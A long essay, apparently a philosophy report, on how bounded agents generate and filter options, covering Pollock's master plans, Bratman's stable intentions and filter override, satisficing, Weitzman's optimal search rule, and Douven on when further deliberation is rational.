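We can prove that the answer is right without listing any policies. The first push of a button removes the block with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53. If a block is still there after a push, it must be greasy, and another push is worth at most $10 − $2 = $8. So no chance can be worth more than $53, and the simple policy gets $53 from each of the 300 chances, or $15,900 in total.

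Pollock takes the example to show that people plan locally, since they ignore states that their chosen plan would never lead to. That seems right, but the example also shows that a very short rule can be the best of an astronomical number of policies, and that an agent can know this. Geffner, in *Selecting Actions and Making Decisions*, reports that research on automated planning has produced tested techniques for exploiting the structure of a problem, some of which remove the need to search. Pollock concedes that general descriptions could shorten a universal plan, but he finds it "preposterous" that they would let a real agent plan for everything it might meet. The blocks example doesn't refute this, because the blocks are all alike, while a real agent meets many different kinds of situation.

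A different problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. Pollock (2000) points out in *Locally Global Planning* that an agent has some chance of being alive at any future date, so a universal plan has no obvious stopping point. Large enough gains or losses late in life could decide which plan is better, and comparing the plans may not even make sense.

How serious this problem is depends on how fast the possible gains grow over time. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of surviving each year and can gain at most 10 in a year. Everything after the first 50 years is then worth at most 100 × 0.9^50, or about 0.5, so it affects the choice between two plans only when they are otherwise very close in value. If the possible gains grow faster than the chance of survival shrinks, there is no such limit, and for every plan there may be a better one with a later reward.

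In *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, Roy (2005) sensibly distinguishes ideal agents from agents with limited powers. Ideal agents need only the complete strategies of game theory, which already cover every contingency. For limited agents, setting up the decision problem matters as much as finding the best move in it.

### Improving a master plan

Pollock's alternative is *locally global planning*. The agent merges all the local plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*, which covers only the circumstances those plans mention. Thirty plans with ten instructions each make a master plan of 300 instructions, while a universal plan for those 300 conditions would need 2^300 instructions.

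The agent judges a local plan by how much it adds to the master plan. For a local plan P and a master plan M, Pollock defines the *marginal expected value* as

MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M).

Suppose the office robot has already adopted the plan to recharge, so its master plan is worth 5. Adding "office 1" would raise this to 15, and adding "office 2" instead would raise it to 13, so their marginal values are 10 and 8. Extending "office 2" to "office 2, then recharge" no longer helps, because the recharge is already in the master plan and the marginal value stays at 8.

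This measure also accounts for how plans affect one another. A plan to eat vanilla ice cream loses much of its value if you also plan to eat a dill pickle first. A new plan that works well by itself may be a bad addition if it ruins an existing one.

Sometimes the agent has to delete an old plan to benefit from a new one. A robot truck that finds a cheaper petrol station should drop its plan to fill up at the first one. Pollock's final rule therefore applies to changes, which may delete several plans and add others. It is rational to make a change C to the master plan M if and only if EV(M after C) > EV(M).

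The agent begins with an empty master plan and repeats this test for as long as it exists. Each adoption remains open to revision, partly because the world changes. The rover may learn that sand of a certain colour is too soft to drive on, or see a sandstorm coming. The other reason is that its reasoning never finishes. There is always more to work out about what might go wrong or what else it could do, but the agent still has to act, so it acts on the best plans it has found so far and replaces them if it finds better ones. (This distinguishes the theory from satisficing, on which an agent may rest content with a plan that is good enough.)

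In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock argues that there may be no best master plan. He expects that an agent can usually improve a master plan by settling a choice it leaves open. *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes one exception. You can go through the left door and take $7 from a transparent box, or go through the right door and choose between a black box and a white one. For all you know, the black box is equally likely to contain $10 or nothing, so planning to go right and take it is worth $5, and the left door seems better. But suppose you learn that a psychologist who knows which box you would in fact take has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. You can then expect $10 by going right and choosing a box once you get there, while deciding on the black box now might make you take the empty one.

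Pollock's theory is closer to the classical one than he suggests by presenting it as a replacement. An agent could keep the classical maxim of choosing the option with the greatest expected value and apply it to the master plans it has thought of. That list is finite, and the plans on it are all alternatives to one another, so the extension argument doesn't apply. If the robot has listed every combination of delivery and recharging, it can follow the maxim by choosing the one worth 15. Pollock's argument counts against requiring an agent to choose the best of all possible plans, but not against requiring it to choose the best plan on its list.

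### What proposes the changes

The test for a change only accepts or rejects changes that the agent proposes, so an agent that never thought of a change would keep an empty master plan forever without breaking the rule. Pollock recognizes this. The first step in his procedure is "choose a change", and he writes that a complete theory must explain how the agent selects the changes it considers, but he offers only a tentative answer.

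Pollock's answer starts from goals, which are states of affairs that the agent would value. The agent works backwards from a goal. It looks for something that would probably achieve the goal if a certain condition held, makes that condition a new goal, and continues until it reaches conditions that already hold. For the agent with $20 in its wallet, the chain might run from having $100, to getting another $80, to finding someone who would lend it, to the friend standing nearby. This method does generate options, and it explains how the agent could think of borrowing without listing every act open to it.

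An agent's goals come from its dispositions to form them. A truck that is low on fuel forms the goal of refuelling. It can't have the permanent goal of never running out, because after one failure that goal would be impossible to achieve and would give the truck no reason to refuel again. Agents also plan for goals that they don't have yet. Someone walking through tiger country takes a gun, although there is no tiger to escape from. Pollock suggests treating escape as a goal in advance, with its value reduced by the probability that no tiger appears.

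New candidates also come from conflicts between plans. When the agent finds that a new plan interferes with an old one, it looks for a repair, such as reordering steps or adding one. To keep this manageable, it assumes that the values of separate plans add up until it finds a reason to think otherwise. Pollock's method assumes that the values usually do add up, that the agent can find the exceptions, and that small repairs are often enough. He defends these claims only in outline.

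A generator of this kind would have trouble with counterfactual mugging. After the coin has landed tails, paying Omega serves no goal the agent can still achieve. If the agent works backwards from the goal of getting $10,000, it finds that the coin would have to have landed heads, which is no longer possible. So it may never form the goal of having $100 to hand over, and may never think of its friend. Planning for hypothetical goals could help an agent that took games like Omega's seriously beforehand, but the agent in the story had never heard of them.

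### Getting stuck

Suppose the truck's owner has adopted the plan to take both loads on one trip, worth 14. Replacing it with a plan to take only the gold lowers the value of the master plan to 9, and so does replacing it with a plan to take only the silver. An agent that tests only one replacement at a time will reject both and stay at 14, although making both trips separately would give it 18.

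This is one reason Pollock allows changes that add several plans at once. Deleting the single trip and adding the other two passes the test, with a marginal value of 4. But the agent still has to think of this change, and Pollock says only that it "occurs to the agent" that it could make two trips.

If changes can be of any size, the rule itself can never trap the agent permanently, because the agent can always move to a better master plan, if one exists, in a single change by deleting everything and adopting the better plan. But there are as many changes to consider as there are master plans. An agent with 30 adopted plans and 30 others in reserve has 60 ways to add or delete one plan and 900 ways to swap one for another, but 2^60, or more than 10^18, ways to combine additions and deletions. The agent can't test all these combinations, and it can get stuck if it tests only small changes.

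Where it gets stuck depends on where it started. An agent that plans for one goal at a time would adopt a trip for the gold, then a trip for the silver, and reach 18 directly. If stronger springs removed the risk of damage, a single trip would be worth 19, but the same agent would miss that plan unless it noticed that the two errands could share a trip. Pollock wants agents to look for such shared steps, which gives the generator another task.

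Policies can produce the same trap. In the coin example from the LessWrong wiki, an agent whose policy is "always $10" gets nothing if it changes only one of its two answers to $20, so it has to change both at once to gain. When the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, the value of changing one answer can be a very poor predictor of the value of changing several. Pollock's default assumption that values add up is least reliable in these cases.

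Steady improvement doesn't guarantee a good result either. If successive changes raise the master plan's value by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 2, so a plan that started 50 short of a better one will always be at least 48 short. Acting also rules out some revisions. For example, once the robot has delivered the document to office 2, it is too late to think of office 1.

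## Existing intentions as a filter on options

Pollock's agent may revise its master plan whenever it thinks of an improvement, but Pollock says little about which improvements it should think about. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a partial answer in his planning theory. He argues that an agent with limited time should use its existing plans to decide what to deliberate about, and should usually leave those plans alone.

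In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman uses a trip of his own as an example. He intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he needs to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, a bus or a cab, but he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the limousine. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost for only the bus and the cab.

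His intention to fly leads him to consider options such as airport buses, which he would hardly have thought about otherwise. His intention to meet his friend removes one option from the candidate list.

Filtering options by existing intentions can save a lot of effort. Suppose a traveller has four flights home, four ways to spend the afternoon and three ways to get to the airport. If he keeps all three questions open, he has 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations to consider. If he settles on a flight and then on the afternoon, he can rule out the limousine because it leaves too early. He then has two ways to the airport left to consider, so he looks at only 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 options in total. At a minute each, that saves 38 minutes, less the short time it takes to rule out the limousine. But he may miss the best combination, as Pollock's robot could by choosing its delivery and its charging station separately.

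Bratman's intention to fly on Sunday won't reduce his deliberation if he keeps asking himself whether to fly. He therefore thinks intentions should be stable, so that by default people don't reconsider them. Stability also helps people coordinate. Bratman's wife can plan to meet him when he lands only if she can rely on him to be on the plane.

### From proposal to decision

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. (Martha Pollack is a computer scientist and not the John Pollock of the previous section.) They thought that decision theory took the competing options as given, while most planning programs found means to a goal but assumed that the world would stand still in the meantime. Their agent has to do both jobs in a world that changes while it thinks. It has five components:

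1. The *means-end reasoner* takes each unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, the reasoner might propose going to the library or to the bookshop.
2. The *opportunity analyser* proposes options in response to changes that the agent notices, including options that serve none of its existing plans.
3. The *compatibility filter* checks each proposal against the plans the agent has adopted and passes on those that fit.
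4. The *filter override* runs alongside the filter. It holds a set of conditions, and if an incompatible option meets one of them, the agent reconsiders the intention that conflicts with it.
5. The *deliberation process* weighs the options that get through and produces new intentions. These become part of the agent's plans and affect the next round.

In this report's terms, the first two components generate options, the next two determine which options reach the candidate list, and the last evaluates those that do. The agent also has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about which acts would achieve which effects. The means-end reasoner presumably won't generate a means that appears in none of these recipes.

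The filter removes more options when the agent's plans are more detailed. Suppose the agent plans to buy a book and then considers spending all its cash on lunch. The lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan that leaves the method of payment open, because the agent can then use a credit card. Leaving gaps in a plan therefore keeps later options available. It also saves the agent from settling details that may change.

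The filter also has to take much less computation than deliberation, or there would be no point in having one. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a filter will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through incompatible options, or "clogged" and block compatible ones.

### When the filter discards the best option

Even a filter that removes only incompatible options can remove the best one. In another of Bratman's examples, someone on the way to the theatre learns of a string quartet concert that same evening. She can't attend both, so the filter discards the concert.

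Suppose she values the play at 50 and the concert at 80, and stopping to reconsider would reduce the value she gets by 5. Reconsidering would then give her 80 − 5 = 75, compared with 50 for keeping to her plan. But if the concert were worth only 53 to her, reconsidering would get her to the better event and give her 48, which is 2 less than keeping to her plan. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an intention that you would have dropped if you had stopped to think about it.

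The override would have to detect that the concert is better by more than 5 without working out how much the concert is worth, because that calculation is what loses her 5. It needs a sign that is quick to check, such as a favourite cellist's name on the poster. Such signs are unreliable, since the cellist may be playing something she can't stand.

No override can get every case right. Bratman and colleagues point out that with a perfect one, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, so it could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option immediately.

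They illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, a robot sent to repair a computer screen. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one.

| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned off the contrast | Yes | She turns it up and saves the cost of a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but deciding takes more time than it is worth |
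| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | She replaces it anyway and has wasted time |
| There is a spare tube of a worse kind | No | She would have kept to her plan anyway, so she saves time |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two is easy | No | She misses a worthwhile improvement |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would delay important work | No | She saves more than she loses |

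If Rosie is more willing to reconsider, she misses fewer good options but reconsiders more often without benefit. Suppose that one in ten of the incompatible options that come up would improve her result by 30, the others would not improve it, and each reconsideration reduces it by 4. If she always reconsiders, she loses 1 per option on average, because 0.1 × 30 − 4 = −1. An override that catches 80% of the good options and is wrongly triggered by 10% of the others gains her an average of 0.08 × 30 − 0.17 × 4 = 1.72 per option. A perfect override would gain her 2.6.

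These gains are per option proposed. If Rosie notices only a tenth of the options that arise, even a perfect override gains her 0.26 per option that arises. If she noticed them all, the imperfect override would gain her more than six times as much.

### Why an ideal agent needs no filter

If an ideal agent's plans are just complete strategies, as Roy argues, the agent has no use for a filter. It has already considered everything it might learn, so nothing it learns later gives it a reason to reconsider. Once it has adopted a strategy, it has nothing left to deliberate about.

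Intentions may still be of some use to an ideal agent. *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) shows that intentions can break ties between equally good plans. This would solve Dai's problem, in which Omega copies an agent and the two copies get $10 each if they choose different letters. If, before being copied, the agent had intended to choose A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2, both copies could follow that intention.

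Roy describes filtering as a way for limited agents to construct the decision problem. A couple deciding between a concert and a football match could also have stayed at home, visited a parent or gone shopping. Their intention to go to one of the two events removes those other options. It also groups the remaining ones, so that going to the concert in a red shirt and going in a blue shirt count as the same option.

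One objection is that the couple would need to list everything they could do before trimming the list, and the full list would be far too long. Roy calls this a serious objection and doesn't claim to answer it fully. He suggests that the trimming may be unconscious, or that we should study processes that start with a few options and add more. The second suggestion would replace the filter with a generator. The 1988 design avoids the objection because its filter receives only what the means-end reasoner and the opportunity analyser propose, but the quality of the list then depends heavily on those two components.

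Roy (2009), in *Intentions and interactive transformations of decision problems*, shows that filtering can also go wrong when several agents do it at once, leaving them with no option compatible with their intentions. Suppose Ann intends to meet Bob at a concert, and Bob intends to meet Ann at a match. Ann rules out the match and Bob rules out the concert, so they can no longer meet. Roy's conditions for avoiding such cases require each agent to take account of the other's intentions.

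### Which options should reopen a plan

Bratman and colleagues didn't specify what should trigger the override. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* examines several later proposals. Pollack and Ringuette tested an agent in Tileworld, a simulated grid where the agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. The holes are worth different numbers of points, and new ones keep appearing. A new hole triggers the agent's override if it is worth more than the current target by a set margin.

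The rule is specific to that task. Suppose an agent has 95 points, wants to reach 100 as soon as possible, and is heading for a distant hole worth 10. If a hole worth 5 appears next to the agent, the agent should switch to it, but the override won't trigger because the new hole is worth less.

Kinny and Georgeff had agents reconsider their intentions at fixed intervals. Agents that never reconsidered before finishing a task did best when the world changed slowly, while those that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very quickly. Cariani thinks a good rule for reconsidering should respond to what has changed, not just to the passage of time.

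A more general rule would compare the overall desirability of the new option with that of the current plan. But working out overall desirability is what deliberation does, so the agent would save almost nothing. Cariani instead proposes comparing *known determinants*, which are the factors behind an option's desirability that the agent can assess at little or no cost. An option triggers the override if, for at least one known determinant *d_i*,

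*d_i*(alternative) − *d_i*(current intention) > τ_*i*,

where τ_*i* is a threshold set separately for each determinant. For the theatregoer, the price of a ticket could be one. If the play costs $60, the concert costs $10 and her threshold is a saving of $40, she should stop and reconsider. If both cost $60 and she would love the concert for reasons that she could discover only by studying the programme, she walks on and misses it.

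The rule compares an option only with the agent's current answer to the same question, such as "what shall I do this evening?" If the agent's plans contain no answer, for instance because the agent has never asked the question, the option can't trigger the override and has to wait until ordinary deliberation reaches the question.

Does this move the problem of generation up a level? To some extent it does. Somebody has to choose the determinants and thresholds, and a poor choice can hide good options just as a short candidate list does. But the set of determinants is small and serves for many decisions, so an agent has a chance to improve it. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could raise its thresholds if it spends too much time on fruitless deliberation, and lower them if it notices too many missed opportunities. (It can't learn from opportunities that it never finds out about.)

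Filtering options by existing intentions also leaves open where the options come from, because the filter can test only options that the agent has already represented. In Tileworld, the agent can see the holes on the grid, but nobody can look over the available policies in that way.

### The charge of plan worship

If the theatregoer can see that she would do better to change her plan, keeping to it merely because she has it seems irrational. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar objection to people who judge rules by their consequences but follow a rule even when they know that breaking it would have better consequences. He called this "superstitious rule-worship".

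Bratman replies that people rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, which are reasonable if they serve the person well enough in the long run. If such a habit leads the theatregoer to barely glance at the poster and walk on, she is acting reasonably, even if a closer look would have changed her mind. But the habits apply only when it isn't obvious whether to reconsider. If it is obvious to her that reconsidering would be worth the effort, she must reconsider, unless she has some reason to distrust her own judgment.

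This seems a good answer to Smart's objection, though it limits what an agent can gain from its plans. Suppose a billionaire will give you $1,000,000 in the morning if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon and would carry out that intention. The toxin will make you ill but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon the money is either in your account or not, and drinking would do you no good. Bratman therefore thinks you should abandon the intention. An accurate scan would show that an agent who follows this advice won't drink the toxin, so that agent doesn't get the money. McClennen's resolute agent does get it, because it would go on to drink the toxin as planned.

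Bratman conjectures that the answer may be different for someone designing a machine. The designer can build in whichever habits do best in the long run, even if they sometimes make the machine keep a plan it would obviously do better to drop. Smart's objection arises only when the same agent has to justify both the habit and the act. Schwarz similarly separates the question of what to do from that of what sort of agent to build.

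Bratman later added another reply. As Millgram explains it in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's book of the same name, people care about governing their own lives and plans are central to doing so, which gives them a further reason on each occasion to do what they planned. Millgram doubts that most people care that much about self-governance, since they often long to be swept away by passion and often rearrange their day by phone. He also points out that an officer carrying out someone else's orders can fail at planning in the same way as a self-governing person, so the same explanation should cover both failures.

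### Earlier mistakes and the first plan

A filter also preserves the faults of earlier choices. If the owner of Pollock's truck has settled on carrying both loads in one trip, the filter blocks any plan to carry just one of them. An override that lets through better options won't help, because carrying either load alone is worth less than the present plan. The owner will consider making two trips only if they come up together as a single option.

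Defenders of the filter can reply that deliberating from scratch wouldn't help someone who hasn't thought of making two trips. They can also point out that an agent who comes to believe a plan won't work gives it up and looks for another way to reach the same goal. But a plan that works fairly well never prompts this search, so the filter may preserve a mediocre plan for longer than a hopeless one.

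The theory also doesn't explain where the first plan comes from. Bratman and colleagues describe an agent that has already adopted some plans. Without any, the means-end reasoner would have nothing to complete and the filter nothing to check proposals against. The first options would have to come from the opportunity analyser, but the paper's closing list of unsolved design problems includes how to propose new options when the agent notices a change. If people never start without plans, because they grow up with habits and with instructions from others, then the quality of a person's first filter depends on other people and on luck.

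The agent facing Omega has a similar problem. An intention to pay would prompt it to look for the missing $80, but it had formed no such intention before the coin toss. Bratman's theory can explain how an agent with a policy of paying comes to think of borrowing, but not how it comes to think of the policy.

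## When it is rational to look for more options

An agent can suspect that its candidate list lacks a good option without knowing what that option is. It can keep looking, but looking takes time and each extra candidate usually raises the best value on the list by less than the one before, so at some point the agent should stop and act.

### Aspiration levels

The standard by which Simon's agent judges an alternative good enough is its *aspiration level*, the lowest value it will accept. He later named this way of choosing *satisficing*. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarise his basic procedure in three steps:

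1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine options one at a time and take the first that meets it.
3. If nothing meets it within a fixed period, change the level and return to step 2.

Simon expected the aspiration level to rise over a series of decisions when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find.

He applied this to someone who is selling a house and must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. A well-informed seller could calculate the lowest offer to accept each day. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that offers are spread evenly between $100,000 and $200,000, and that the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The seller can expect $150,000 on average on the last day, so on the day before, they should accept anything above that. With two days left, the seller can therefore expect $162,500 on average, which is the lowest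 offer to accept with three days left. The same method gives the lowest acceptable offer for each earlier day. But Simon pointed out that the calculation requires almost complete information about the offers to come. A seller who lacks it will start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust the price until somebody meets it.

Used-car dealers do much the same, according to a study that Artinger and colleagues describe. Nearly all of them start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. A dealership may ask less for one of two almost identical cars because it has been there longer. Dealers cut prices sooner in densely populated areas with many competitors, where a week without a sale is stronger evidence that the price is too high. They seem to have fitted the procedure to local conditions, though another procedure might still earn more.

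House sellers and car dealers wait for offers, but an agent that needs a new policy has to think of one. When Simon gave students and friends a problem with a fixed set of alternatives, they were extremely reluctant to keep to them. One alternative would bring either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't compute, and they tried to invent others that depended less on the event.

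### The optimal search rule

An agent that knows enough about what it might find can calculate exactly when to stop looking. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considers an agent with several possible sources of reward, which economists now usually describe as closed boxes. The agent knows the probability distribution of the reward in each box but must pay a fee to open it. It can open as many boxes as it likes, in any order, and keep the best reward it has found.

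For each box, the agent works out a *reservation value* *z*, which solves the equation

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)].

Here *c* is the fee, *x* is the unknown reward, and E stands for the average over everything the box might contain. If the agent already has a reward of *z*, the right-hand side is the average amount by which opening the box would improve on it, and this equals the fee. Under *Pandora's rule*, as *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) sets it out, the agent always opens the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and stops when its best find is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

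Suppose all the boxes are alike, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fee of 0.02. Opening a box then improves on *z* by (1 − *z*)²/2 on average. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives (1 − *z*)² = 0.04, so *z* = 0.8, and the agent should stop once it has an option worth at least 0.8. The table compares this with other stopping levels for an agent that never runs out of boxes.

| Stop at the first option worth at least | Average number examined | Average value of that option | Value minus search costs |
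|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The optimal rule also sets an aspiration level, and a satisficer who happened to choose 0.7 would do almost as well. Aiming too high is worse than aiming too low. A level of 0.95 loses more than 0.22 compared with the best level, while 0.65, which is too low by the same amount, loses about 0.03.

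When the boxes differ, the agent should sometimes start with one that looks worse by most ordinary measures. Suppose an agent can ask two advisers for a plan. The steady adviser charges 5 and supplies a plan worth 50 or 70 with equal probability. The erratic adviser charges 8 and supplies a plan worth 120 a fifth of the time and a worthless one otherwise. The steady adviser has the higher average, the lower fee, the better worst case and the smaller spread. But the steady adviser's reservation value is 60 and the erratic adviser's is 80, so the agent should ask the erratic adviser first.

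If it starts with the steady adviser, it gets at most 70 and should then consult the other one anyway, for an expected result of 59. If it starts with the erratic adviser, it can skip the second fee whenever it gets the plan worth 120, which raises its expected result to 60. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for an example of Weitzman's, where the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

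### What the rule assumes

The optimal rule requires the agent to know the costs of searching and the distribution of values among options it hasn't seen, and it can do badly if the agent gets the distribution wrong. Suppose the agent believes that values run from 0 to 1 when they actually run from 0 to 0.7. It will wait forever for an option worth 0.8. A satisficer who starts at 0.8 and lowers the level by 0.1 after every five failures will reach 0.6 after examining ten options, at a total cost of 0.2. There is a 79% chance that at least one of those ten meets the new level, and the satisficer can choose it if earlier options are still available.

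According to Artinger and colleagues, an agent can calculate the best stopping rule when it knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, or at least how the unseen options are distributed. Satisficing with any other aspiration level is then typically inferior. When the agent can't foresee what might happen, or can't compute the answer, a simple procedure may beat a complicated one built on wrong assumptions. Artinger and colleagues recommend testing rival procedures against each other on new cases.

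Weitzman also assumes that the boxes are independent, so a disappointing box reveals nothing about the others and is never a reason to give up. But when all the ideas come from one mind working on one problem, early failures often suggest that more will follow. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be fertile or barren. Each hour of thought costs $2 and has a 50% chance of producing a plan worth $10 if the problem is fertile, but no chance if it is barren. The first hour has a 25% chance of success, so its expected value is $2.50 and the agent should think. If that hour produces nothing, the probability that the problem is fertile falls to one third. The expected value of another hour is then about $1.67, so the agent should stop. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) notes that little is known about the optimal rule when the rewards may be correlated in any way.

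An agent that doesn't know the distribution can still decide when to stop looking if it knows how many options there are. In the *secretary problem*, an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, can rank only those seen so far, and can't call anyone back. To maximise the chance of hiring the best, the employer should interview about 37% of the candidates without hiring any, then hire the next one who is better than all of those. This rule is impractical when there are very many options. An agent using it to choose among the 4.3 billion policies for five yes-or-no observations would have to examine about 1.6 billion before it could accept one.

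Weitzman's agent can also see all the boxes before opening any, whereas nobody starts with a full list of policies to inspect. But an agent can search for policies in various ways, such as asking a friend, reading, or working backwards from a goal. We can treat each of these methods as a box that takes some effort to open and has a range of possible results. Weitzman's rule then applies to option generation, because the agent can use it to choose which method to try next, though only from methods it has already thought of.

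### Deciding how long to decide

How long to search is itself a decision, with options such as stopping now or continuing for a week. Working out which is best takes time, so perhaps the agent should first decide how long to spend on that. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, quotes the economist John Conlisk's notation for this regress. P is the original problem, and F(P) is that problem with the cost of deliberating about P added. Solving F(P) also takes deliberation, which leads to F(F(P)) and so on. The later problems may be harder than P. Economists with opposite views have used the regress, some to justify ignoring deliberation costs and others to argue that no theory of optimal choice can include them.

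One reply is that the agent can rely on past success, adopting an aspiration level that has served it well and changing it when it stops working. Simon granted that we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if an agent could measure the cost of discovering alternatives in the same units as their payoffs, but his central argument was that agents generally don't know these costs. As with the override in Bratman's design, the agent also can't learn from what it misses. A buyer who always takes the first adequate flat never learns what they would have found with another week of looking.

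Another reply is to consider how much computation a procedure requires when choosing it. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) model an agent that chooses an algorithm and whose utility depends on both the algorithm's complexity and the result. In their example, someone shows you a large number and asks whether it is prime. You get $1,000 for the right answer, lose $1,000 for a wrong one, and get $1 if you pass. Suppose one algorithm is always right but uses time worth $1,200 to you. Another costs $5, settles 30% of the numbers correctly and passes on the rest. The first is worth −$200 and the second is worth 0.3 × $1,000 + 0.7 × $1 − $5 = $295.70, so the second is the better choice.

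An agent usually can't be sure how long an algorithm will run or whether its answer will be right, so Halpern and colleagues give the agent probabilities for both. Some of the possibilities it then considers are mathematically impossible, such as a number being prime when it isn't. This approach also gives a value to hints. Suppose a safe contains a secret and opens with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits reduces the number of combinations left to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million, but the usual calculation gives those digits no value because they reveal nothing about the secret. Similarly, an agent can benefit from learning where to look for a policy before it has any idea what the policy is.

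"Complexity" can include the difficulty of finding the algorithm, which comes close to counting the effort of generating options. But the model takes the set of algorithms as given and leaves out the effort of comparing them all. A real agent would have to think of the algorithms before it could compare them, so the regress continues unless it can pick a good one without working out which is best.

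Weatherson argues that a rational agent follows the procedure that in fact solves F(P), but doesn't have to compute that it does so. The agent only needs dispositions that make it act as if it had done the calculation. It therefore has no further problem to solve, and the regress never starts. He adds that every theory needs something like this, since a finite creature that had to consult another rule before following any rule would never do anything.

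Weatherson argues for stopping at F(P) rather than P because agents have limited powers of calculation as well as limited information. We already allow for limited information when we rank acts by expected utility instead of by how they will actually turn out, and it would be arbitrary to allow for one limit and ignore the other. Suppose someone offers a reward for correctly saying whether a long logical formula is true in every case, and a computer will tell you for a small fee. If you can't work out the answer yourself, you should pay rather than guess, even though the best possible act is to announce the right answer straight away and save the fee. An unlimited reasoner would have no use for the computer, so you aren't trying to approximate what one would do.

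In ordinary life this means ignoring many possibilities. Weatherson describes a shopper, David, who takes the nearest undamaged can of chickpeas. One of the cans is presumably very slightly better than the rest, but finding it would take more effort than the difference is worth. David does open the egg carton, because eggs crack more often and it is easy to look inside. He works with a simplified model of the supermarket, and whether a risk belongs in it depends on how probable the problem is, how much it matters and how much effort it takes to check.

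Some psychologists have found that people who try to maximise end up less satisfied. In one study, they got jobs with higher salaries but liked them less. Weatherson is rightly cautious about these findings. Another way of separating maximisers from satisficers showed no such difference, and even if maximisers are less happy, it doesn't follow that a particular maximiser would benefit from becoming a satisficer.

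Weatherson's reply stops the regress but offers no guidance. Being told to have good dispositions doesn't help someone decide whether to search for another day. He could say that a theory of rationality needn't offer such guidance, since the maxim "maximise expected utility" doesn't explain how to do the arithmetic either. But it is also unclear whether procedures that the agent has never heard of count, so the dilemma about unconsidered policies arises again for procedures. It is a little less severe here, because an agent uses the same procedure many times and can notice when it fails.

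Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, treats the effort of deliberation as an excuse. A choice that fails to maximise utility can still be rational if the agent couldn't identify a better one, or if the decision wasn't important enough to justify the effort. An easy way of finding the best option removes that excuse. On this view, whether the agent with $20 in its wallet is at fault for not thinking of its friend depends partly on how easily it could have asked itself who nearby had money.

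### Douven on further deliberation

These replies don't settle what expected utility theory should imply about an agent that stops too soon. Igor Douven takes this up in *Decision Theory and the Rationality of Further Deliberation* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2002). He objects that Bayesian decision theory, which combines expected utility with probabilities that represent degrees of belief, relies on the fiction that the agent simply has its options. He argues that the theory therefore leaves out facts we normally consider vital when judging a decision.

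Suppose two people each have a month to raise money for an operation. Each has thought of selling their car or taking an expensive loan, and prefers to sell. One sells the car within the hour. The other thinks for a day, comes up with nothing better and then sells too. Both choices score the same under the formula, since each person took the better of two listed options. But the first person was hasty, even if there was nothing else to find.

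Adding "think for another day" to the list doesn't fix this. Thinking is an act, so the formula ought to be able to rank it, but the value of the day depends on the options it would bring to mind. The agent needs the day because it can't yet describe those options, so it can't calculate their expected utilities.

Douven proposes amending the theory to allow for options that result from deliberation, while keeping it recognisably Bayesian. The simplest such amendment gives the agent beliefs about how productive its thinking is, but not about what it will think of. Suppose selling the car is worth 50. In similar predicaments, a day's thought has turned up a better option a quarter of the time, and those options were better by 40 on average. A day's thought is therefore worth 0.25 × 40 = 10. If it costs 3, the agent should think before selling. If thinking had helped only one time in twenty,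 the day would be worth 2 and the agent should sell at once.

The figure of 10 estimates the right-hand side of Weitzman's equation when the value in hand is 50. The agent takes this estimate from its record instead of deriving it from a known distribution. That makes the rule usable, and it explains what was wrong with selling the car within the hour. But the record has to come from similar cases, and the agent must judge which cases are similar. Someone who has raised money before can draw on that experience, but someone who has just met Omega has no record of thinking up policies for such beings. They could classify the situation as a bet, a loan or a joke, and each classification would give a different estimate.

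### When a new possibility comes to mind

If the search succeeds, the agent represents something it didn't represent before. Philosophers and economists call this *awareness growth*. The usual Bayesian rule for changing beliefs doesn't cover it, because when an agent learns that something is true, the rule redistributes probability only among possibilities to which the agent had already given a probability.

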